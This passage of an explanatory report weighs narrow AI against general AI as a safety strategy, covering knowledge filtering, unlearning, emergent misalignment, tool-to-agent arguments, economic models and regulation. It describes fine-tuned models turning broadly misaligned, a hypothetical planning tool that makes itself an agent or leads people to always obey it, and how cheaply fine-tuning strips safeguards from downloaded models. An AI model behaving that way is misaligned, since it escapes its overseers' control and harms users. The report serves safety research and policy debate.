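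| How they removed biology | Steps to relearn it |
|---|---|
| Unlearning, after ordinary training | 50 |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 350 |
| Confining biology to removable parts | 350 |

Confinement did as well as the stricter filter in this test and preserved more knowledge of medicine and chemistry, but it made training on general knowledge about 5 or 6 per cent less efficient.

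The method's main advantage is that it can tolerate mistakes in the labels. In a separate experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the removal, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled amount. Once the part of the model reserved for Spanish had learned some from the labelled stories, training on the unlabelled ones mostly changed that part too.

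Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. They added separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a programming language called Lisp to a model's shared core. For an input x, the output of each such layer is

core(x) + m₁ × virology(x) + m₂ × cybersecurity(x) + m₃ × nuclear(x) + m₄ × Lisp(x)

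where each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Four switches give 2⁴ = 16 combinations, so a company could give vaccine researchers the virology module without giving it to everyone. Training five filtered models, one without any of these subjects and four with one each, would cost about five times as much as training this single model. In models with between 50 million and 5 billion weights, switching off a module had nearly the same effect as filtering out its subject.

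The removal was far from complete when Roland and colleagues labelled only half the data. With the relevant modules off, the model predicted text on the removed subjects about as well as an ordinary model that was 60 per cent of the way through training. The figure for filtering was 85 per cent, so the modules removed considerably more. Some of what remained was probably knowledge of ordinary language. Roland and colleagues warn that clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one. They also don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

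### Suppressing knowledge after training

Unlearning takes less work than either of these approaches because developers can apply it to a finished model by changing the weights. Shilov and colleagues' result suggests that it is a weak safeguard, since the model recovered its biology knowledge in 50 steps. O'Brien and colleagues found that a related method, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a subject, stopped working after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, so someone could undo the safeguard by accident while adapting the model for a harmless purpose.

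The scrambling method had one advantage over filtering. It could stop a model from using dangerous information in a passage it had just read, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining the two methods. But none of their defences survived an attack that used both fine-tuning and a passage containing the answer.

The researchers who met in Singapore in 2026 reached a similar conclusion. They considered careful selection of training data the best current way to make downloadable models resist harmful changes, but said that experiments with it are expensive and prone to error, and that nobody yet knows which kinds of ability it works for. They thought unlearning could make models safer, though with some loss of useful abilities. But the best methods meant to resist tampering had withstood only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning.

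All these methods produce a general model with a gap in its knowledge, whereas the proposal calls for a system with little ability outside one field. A language model that knows no virology can still write software, make plans and talk to people. This gap is a useful protection against someone who wants to make a biological weapon, but it does much less to prevent an AI from escaping human control.

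The abilities that matter most for loss of control may be the hardest to remove by filtering training data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works well for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but poorly for general tendencies such as producing abusive text. Deception and persuasion seem closer to general tendencies, because they appear throughout novels, news and everyday conversation. Removing every example would probably ruin a language model. A system trained only on orbits or protein structures doesn't need this filtering, because its data contains no such examples.

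### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

Fine-tuning a general model for one task can also affect its behavior far outside that task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write computer code with security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how the models also began to give toxic and otherwise harmful answers to ordinary questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this "emergent misalignment". The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the insecure code was presented as educational material.

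Other researchers have since produced the effect with different kinds of bad advice. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried changing the pace of training on similar advice so that the model would learn the task without becoming broadly misaligned, but found no meaningful improvement.

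The evidence is mixed on whether narrow training is harmless when the examples are good. The controls in the original experiment suggest that it is. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a public website, and even the most upvoted answers caused some misalignment, though less than the most downvoted.

One explanation is that a general model has learned to imitate many kinds of character, and that training on bad examples makes it act more like the bad characters. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for internal features that became stronger when they fine-tuned four models on harmful data. Several were related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm. Strengthening a single feature could make a well-behaved model misaligned in up to 62 per cent of cases, and adjusting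 features in a misaligned model could restore almost normal behaviour. They then searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found many stories about villains and domination.

A related feature, associated with a "toxic persona", may give developers an early warning of misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it became more active when as little as 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data was incorrect.

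These experiments are evidence against making a specialised system by fine-tuning a general one, since the result keeps its broad abilities and may become more likely to misuse them. They are much weaker evidence against systems that are narrow from the start. If Vetter and colleagues are right, the harmful characters come from the broad text a model is trained on before fine-tuning, and a protein predictor is not trained on such text. Zhang and colleagues discuss another possible cause, that fine-tuning makes a model forget its earlier safety training. This would not affect a protein predictor either, because it has had no safety training.

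None of the experiments tested a system that was narrow from the start, so the claim that it would be immune is an inference. Such a system could still fail within its own field. A program trained on incorrect orbits would give incorrect orbits, which could be disastrous if people relied on it to deflect an asteroid. For the same reason, developers who followed Bengio and colleagues' idea of training narrow agents on examples written by a general model would need to check those examples carefully.

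### Specialised and general systems in 2026

AlphaFold set a new standard for predicting protein structures with a design and training data chosen for that purpose. Developers can also train driving systems mostly on driving. In both fields, they have plenty of relevant data and a fairly clear way to tell whether an answer is right, which may explain much of the success of specialised systems there.

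Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence*, built a much more specialized language model. It has only 37.5 million weights, and they trained it on 60,000 computer-generated problems about how rotating shafts bend and wear out. It passed all their automatic checks of structure and numerical consistency on new problems of the same kind. When they asked it about history or literature, it produced repetitive, incoherent text.

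This shows that a language model can be useful in one field and almost useless elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that a specialist model can be strong, because an ordinary engineering program had already solved all the training problems. Leitão Filho and colleagues did not compare their model with a general model fine-tuned on the same data, and no engineers assessed their model's answers. The model also failed to end its answer properly on 15 per cent of the hardest problems.

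*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that specialists will generally outperform generalists. Computing power and data are limited, so a system that uses them all on one task should do better at it than a system that divides them among many. Learning several tasks can also make a network worse at each if the tasks require conflicting changes to its weights. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that an AI that also folds laundry would predict protein structures as well as a specialist, unless it contained something like a specialist.

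Goldfeder and colleagues think people overestimate the value of generality because they mistakenly believe human intelligence is general. The chess champion Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant only compared with other humans, since computers play far better. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk have objected that the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never have enough of these, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

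Goldfeder and colleagues rely partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method is best for every possible problem. But the theorem gives equal weight to problems with no useful pattern, whereas real tasks often have a lot in common. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning related tasks together can help, as it did in the parity experiment. The theorem therefore can't settle whether a protein specialist would benefit from reading chemistry papers or learning to write software.

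Goldfeder and colleagues' argument also only partly supports the idea that specialisation is safer. They want the field to aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", an AI that can quickly learn to outperform people at anything they can do, and to do useful tasks they can't. Such an AI might have only a few skills at any given time, but it could learn persuasion or hacking when it needed them, so it would be general in the sense that matters for loss of control. A collection of fixed specialists, which they also recommend for some important uses, would be much closer to the narrow AI proposal.

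General models have meanwhile done some extremely difficult specialised work. Williams reported that Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, a general-purpose model. This doesn't show that a system trained only on mathematics would have done worse. If general models also matched specialists at work such as predicting protein structures, developers would have less reason, apart from safety, to build a system for one field.

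Leitão Filho and colleagues suggest that a general model could pass questions that need special expertise to the right specialist model and answer the rest itself. This might give better answers than either kind of model alone, but it would not avoid the risks of general AI, because it would still use a general model.

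## Whether companies and governments would keep to narrow systems

Even if engineers could build a specialised system for every protective job, companies would have reasons to build general ones. Relins and Birks (2026) point out in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that a narrow tool needs suitable training data and specialist engineers, whereas giving a general model another job takes little more than writing a prompt. Companies also have reasons to let their systems act without waiting for people.

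### Why tools tend to become agents

The independent researcher Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will be more intelligent than tools and will outcompete them in the market. Customers usually want a result more than advice. Someone who asks Google Maps for a route wants to arrive, and might be happy not to drive at all. Having a person approve every step also slows the work, and the delay matters more as the AI gets faster.

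Suppose an AI takes nine hours to do a job and a person takes one hour to check it. Removing the person would cut the total from ten hours to nine. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, its part takes about five minutes but checking still takes an hour, so removing the person would make the job about 12 times faster. Under Amdahl's law, if a step that can't be sped up takes a fraction h of the original time, the whole job can never become more than 1/h times faster. Here checking takes a tenth of the original time, so the limit is ten times.

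A person working with an AI system may also stop contributing much. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the program suggested moves and people picked among them. Gwern writes that by about 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square.

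On intelligence, Gwern argues that an agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and which experiments to run. For example, a machine might have 1,024 settings, with each test showing only whether one setting is too high. A program that chooses its own tests can find the limit in ten by starting in the middle and halving the range each time, while one that is given tests in random order will usually need hundreds.

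Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is never worse than the best tool. An agent can choose to only answer questions, so it can match the tool where acting doesn't help and beat it where acting does. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to act, and it compares only performance. A buyer who also counts the harm an agent might do could reasonably prefer the tool. Gwern accepts that laws and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

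Gwern's argument is weaker against specialised systems than against tools. Many of the choices Gwern describes happen inside the computation, such as which part of an image to examine closely, and a program can make them without any power over the outside world. A specialised system can also be an agent, as DART's steering software was. Gwern gives good reason to expect asteroid-deflection software to become more autonomous, but none to expect it to learn skills outside its task, such as persuasion.

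Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* makes a separate argument, which he calls somewhat weaker. Suppose someone asks a planning tool for the best way to reach a goal with the resources available. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be smarter than anyone who would carry out the plan. So for almost any goal, the best plan may be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The plan doesn't have to say so openly. It could turn the tool into an agent as a side effect, or lead people to consult the tool so often that they always do what it recommends.

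One commenter objected that a tool told to do a limited task and stop would not create an agent that carries on. Armstrong answered that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, and the plan can still be to turn the tool into an agent. His argument requires a tool that understands itself well enough to include itself in its plans, which an asteroid planner that represents only orbits and rockets can't do. Armstrong said the argument certainly works in a toy example, and that the question is how far it extends beyond one.

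AI agents' progress on freelance work has supported Gwern's economic argument. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gives agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2.

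Developers and customers brought this about deliberately, so it is not evidence for Armstrong's mechanism. Another commenter on his post came closer to what happened by asking how to stop people from making a tool more like an agent "because each little bit seems like a good idea at the time".

The index includes no specialised systems, so it can't show whether general agents would outperform them at the tasks they were built for. The agent still failed on more than half of the projects, which gives clients a reason to keep checking its work. Some narrow tools have also faced little pressure to become more general. Biologists use AlphaFold to get a predicted structure, and they would gain little if it could also do unrelated tasks.

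### What staying with tools would cost

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, compared two imagined economies between 2025 and 2045. In "Tool World", AI consists of narrow systems that help people work. In "Agent World", AI can replace workers entirely and make more copies of itself. The basic equations for output are

Tool World: Y = K^α × (A × H)^(1 − α)

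Agent World: Y = K^α × (A × (H + ωN))^(1 − α)

Here Y is output, K is physical capital, A is the level of technology, H is the number of human workers and N is the number of AI agents. Each agent does the work of ω people, and Sytsma varied ω from 1 to 10. He set α, which determines how much output depends on capital, to 0.35. If agents doubled the effective workforce and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by 2^0.65, a rise of about 57 per cent.

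Most of the difference comes from growth over time. The number of agents depends on how much computing equipment the economy has, and agents also do research, which raises A. In Tool World, AI makes human researchers more productive, but the number of people limits the amount of research.

Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. Average growth was 2.0 per cent a year in Tool World and 5.8 per cent in Agent World. By 2045, Agent World's economy was on average about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's, though a few runs with explosive growth raised that average a great deal. The median gap in growth was 2.6 percentage points, which over 20 years would make Agent World's economy only about 1.65 times as large. In 2 per cent of runs, Tool World grew faster.

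The comparison favours agents by design. It assumes that they are already safe, that they can replace human labour perfectly, and that the change causes no unemployment or unrest. Sytsma presents the two worlds as extremes, not predictions. A mixed economy might gain much less than Agent World, since growth rose only slightly in runs where agents made up less than a quarter of the research workforce.

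Sytsma then calculated that Tool World's other benefits, such as safety, would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times one year's GDP, depending on how much a planner dislikes risk, to make up for the lost output. He considers that total, which covers the whole period, a fairly low bar. If people valued avoiding a catastrophe at 100 years of GDP (an invented figure), a reduction in risk of 2.8 percentage points would justify staying with tools. If the gap in growth continued after 2045, he estimates that the benefits would have to be worth 2.4 to 7.7 times annual GDP.

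A policy can leave everyone better off and still fail, because whoever abandons it keeps most of the gain and shares the risk with others. Suppose each of two countries would gain three years' worth of GDP by adopting agents, but each adoption would create a risk that costs each country two years' worth. Whatever the other country does, adopting leaves a country better off by 3 − 2 = 1. But if both adopt, each ends up with 3 − 4 = −1, so both would have done better with tools. Sytsma's model leaves this problem out because it has only one economy. In its median run, though, letting agents start copying themselves one year earlier was worth about 60 per cent of annual GDP, which suggests how strong the temptation to adopt them could be.

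### Aguirre's gates

Aguirre thinks governments can change these incentives by preventing the development of AI that is at once highly autonomous, general and intelligent. He would start by legally barring developers from using more than 10²⁷ operations to train a system, or running one at more than 10²⁰ operations per second. The speed limit would reduce one advantage that Gwern expects agents to have over people.

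Few companies make advanced chips, so governments could enforce the limits mainly through the supply chain. Manufacturers could build chips that connect only to approved partners, or that stop working unless a regulator keeps renewing their licence. A chip could also prove roughly where it is by how quickly it answers a signal. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the sender.

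Aguirre admits that these limits would probably not prevent general AI unless they were quite low. He therefore adds strict liability, which would make developers pay for harm even if nobody could prove they were careless. It would apply to systems that combine all three properties, and in some cases executives could face criminal charges. A developer could escape strict liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow or passive, or that it came with sufficient guarantees of safety and control. A self-driving car, for instance, would remain under existing rules.

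Aguirre would regulate an expert virology system more strictly even if it were narrow and only answered questions. This makes sense because people could deliberately misuse it. He also accepts that forgoing general AI would delay some medical advances. But people who wait can still build general AI later, whereas they may not be able to undo a disaster.

To show how quickly better methods could weaken the limits, Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computing needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the most capable systems, then after five years developers could match today's 10²⁷-operation model with

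10²⁷ / 2.5⁵ ≈ 10²⁵ operations.

Regulators would have to lower the limit repeatedly, and in time it would begin to affect ordinary computers.

### A preference for narrow tools in public services

Governments can also favour narrow systems when they buy AI. Relins and Birks, who study policing in Britain, recommend that public bodies use a narrow tool wherever one will do the job and they have the data and expertise to build it. Under this principle, which they call "technological parsimony", an agency that chooses a general model should record why no narrow tool was suitable.

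One reason to keep to narrow systems is that people can test them much more thoroughly than general ones. A program that compares two faces has a defined task and a measurable error rate, and researchers can check whether it makes more mistakes with one ethnic group than another. A general model might summarise a witness statement accurately but leave out the detail that matters. To find the omission, a police officer would have to read the whole statement, which is the work the model was meant to save.

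Relins and Birks say that a tool should be classified by its underlying model rather than its interface, so a police tool with a single button is still general-purpose AI if a language model does any part of its work. They want police forces to stop using general models operationally until researchers have developed good ways to test them for particular policing tasks.

Advocates of a rule favouring narrow tools concede that often no suitable one will exist, and that narrow systems have also done harm in criminal justice. They are concerned with ordinary errors and unfairness, but the same rule could apply to systems built to reduce catastrophic risk. Governments are the main customers for asteroid defence and disease surveillance, and they can insist on a narrow tool even when private buyers prefer general ones. The rule would not stop a company from building a general model for other customers.

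### Where treaties and laws draw the line

Draft treaties mostly restrict AI by the amount of computing power used, not by how narrow a system is. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide limit on the computing power developers could use. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, has drafted a stricter agreement, to be led by the United States and China. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the agreement would require monitoring of training runs above 10²² operations and ban those above 10²⁴.

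Setting a computing threshold for monitoring would exempt many narrow systems without mentioning them. Aguirre says that training AlphaFold took about 100,000 times less computing than training GPT-4. If GPT-4 took around 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a common outside estimate, AlphaFold took about 2 × 10²⁰, a fiftieth of the amount that would trigger monitoring. For larger projects, *Article IV* of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty would let an international council grant exemptions by a two-thirds vote. It names self-driving vehicles and medical technology as possible examples. The council would have to judge each case, because the draft gives no general test of narrowness.

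Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would restrict AI systems partly by their abilities. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A chess engine or a protein predictor would fall outside this definition, but some existing general models might arguably fall within it. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. The pause would last until a new federal department had staff and rules.

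The table applies the three proposals to two real systems and two invented ones.

| System and training operations | MIRI | Sanders and Casar | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, about 2 × 10²⁰ | No oversight | No pause | No report |
| DeepSeek-V3, a general language model, 3 × 10²⁴ | Ban on any new run this large | Below the pause level | Below the reporting level |
| Invented driving system, 2 × 10²⁵ | Needs an exemption | Pause until rules exist | Must report, but ordinary liability |
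| Invented general agent, 2 × 10²⁷ | Ban | Pause, or permanent ban if it matches people broadly | Ban |

The amount of computing a system uses is a weak test of how general it is. Two of the proposals would stop the driving system unless officials made an exception, even though it is no more general than a small driving system. The ability test in Sanders and Casar's bill deals with this better, though officials would need a way to decide which systems are too broad.

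The ban on AI "superintelligence" proposed by Casar and Sanders could also apply to narrow systems. The bill would ban AI with certain warning signs, including the ability to help design biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, and he expressed hope for medical breakthroughs.

### The policy position in late 2026

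Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Several employees of leading AI companies supported it. President Trump has resisted calls for greater oversight and describes AI as a race with China. Roll Call reported that he told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Aguirre argues against this view in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*, saying that such a race only decides which nation "superintelligence gets first".

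The measures with more support would leave companies free to build general AI. In December, the White House said six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed new laws on AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). They would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. A company with a much stronger new model might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, and his plan would regulate the pace of general AI development rather than replace general AI with narrow systems.

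He also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. This is evidence that a company can hold back voluntarily, at least briefly. But in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days. Supporters of limits therefore want laws and treaties that would bind Anthropic's competitors too.

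*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the published version of MIRI's plan, concedes that the political will for it does not yet exist. Inspection would also be difficult because harmless AI work is hard to tell from dangerous work, as one of MIRI's researchers acknowledged in a talk about the proposal, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* A narrow system and a general one can run on the same chips, so an inspector who sees only how much electricity a site uses may not be able to tell which one the site is training.

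### General models that people can already download

A ban on new general models would not remove the ones that people have already downloaded. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), an earlier version of MIRI's plan, accepts that governments can't feasibly stop people from using these models. It would instead prevent large changes to them by banning further training above 10²³ operations.

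That limit could stop someone from turning an old model into a much stronger one, but it would not protect the safeguards already in it. A common estimate for the computing needed to train a model is

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens.

O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning test used a model with 6.9 billion weights and 300 million tokens of text. One pass through that text takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 8,000 times less than the limit. With a trillion-weight model, it would take about 2 × 10²¹ operations, which is still too few even to require monitoring. Making a downloaded model more autonomous may require no training.

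It is therefore better to act before release. Aguirre would not exempt downloadable models from safety rules, and he wants regulators to assume that people will remove any safeguard that can be removed. He compares the necessary restrictions on publication to those on the details of nuclear weapons. The Sanders and Casar definition covers models that someone could "easily" modify, which might have a similar effect because a developer could not avoid the ban just by suppressing an ability.

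Keeping the strongest models private would give more power to the companies and governments that hold them. Supporters of open models see this as a reason to publish the weights. Aguirre doubts that publishing them would spread power much, since Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate operating systems despite free alternatives. He would rather have public or non-profit organisations develop some AI under strong safety rules.
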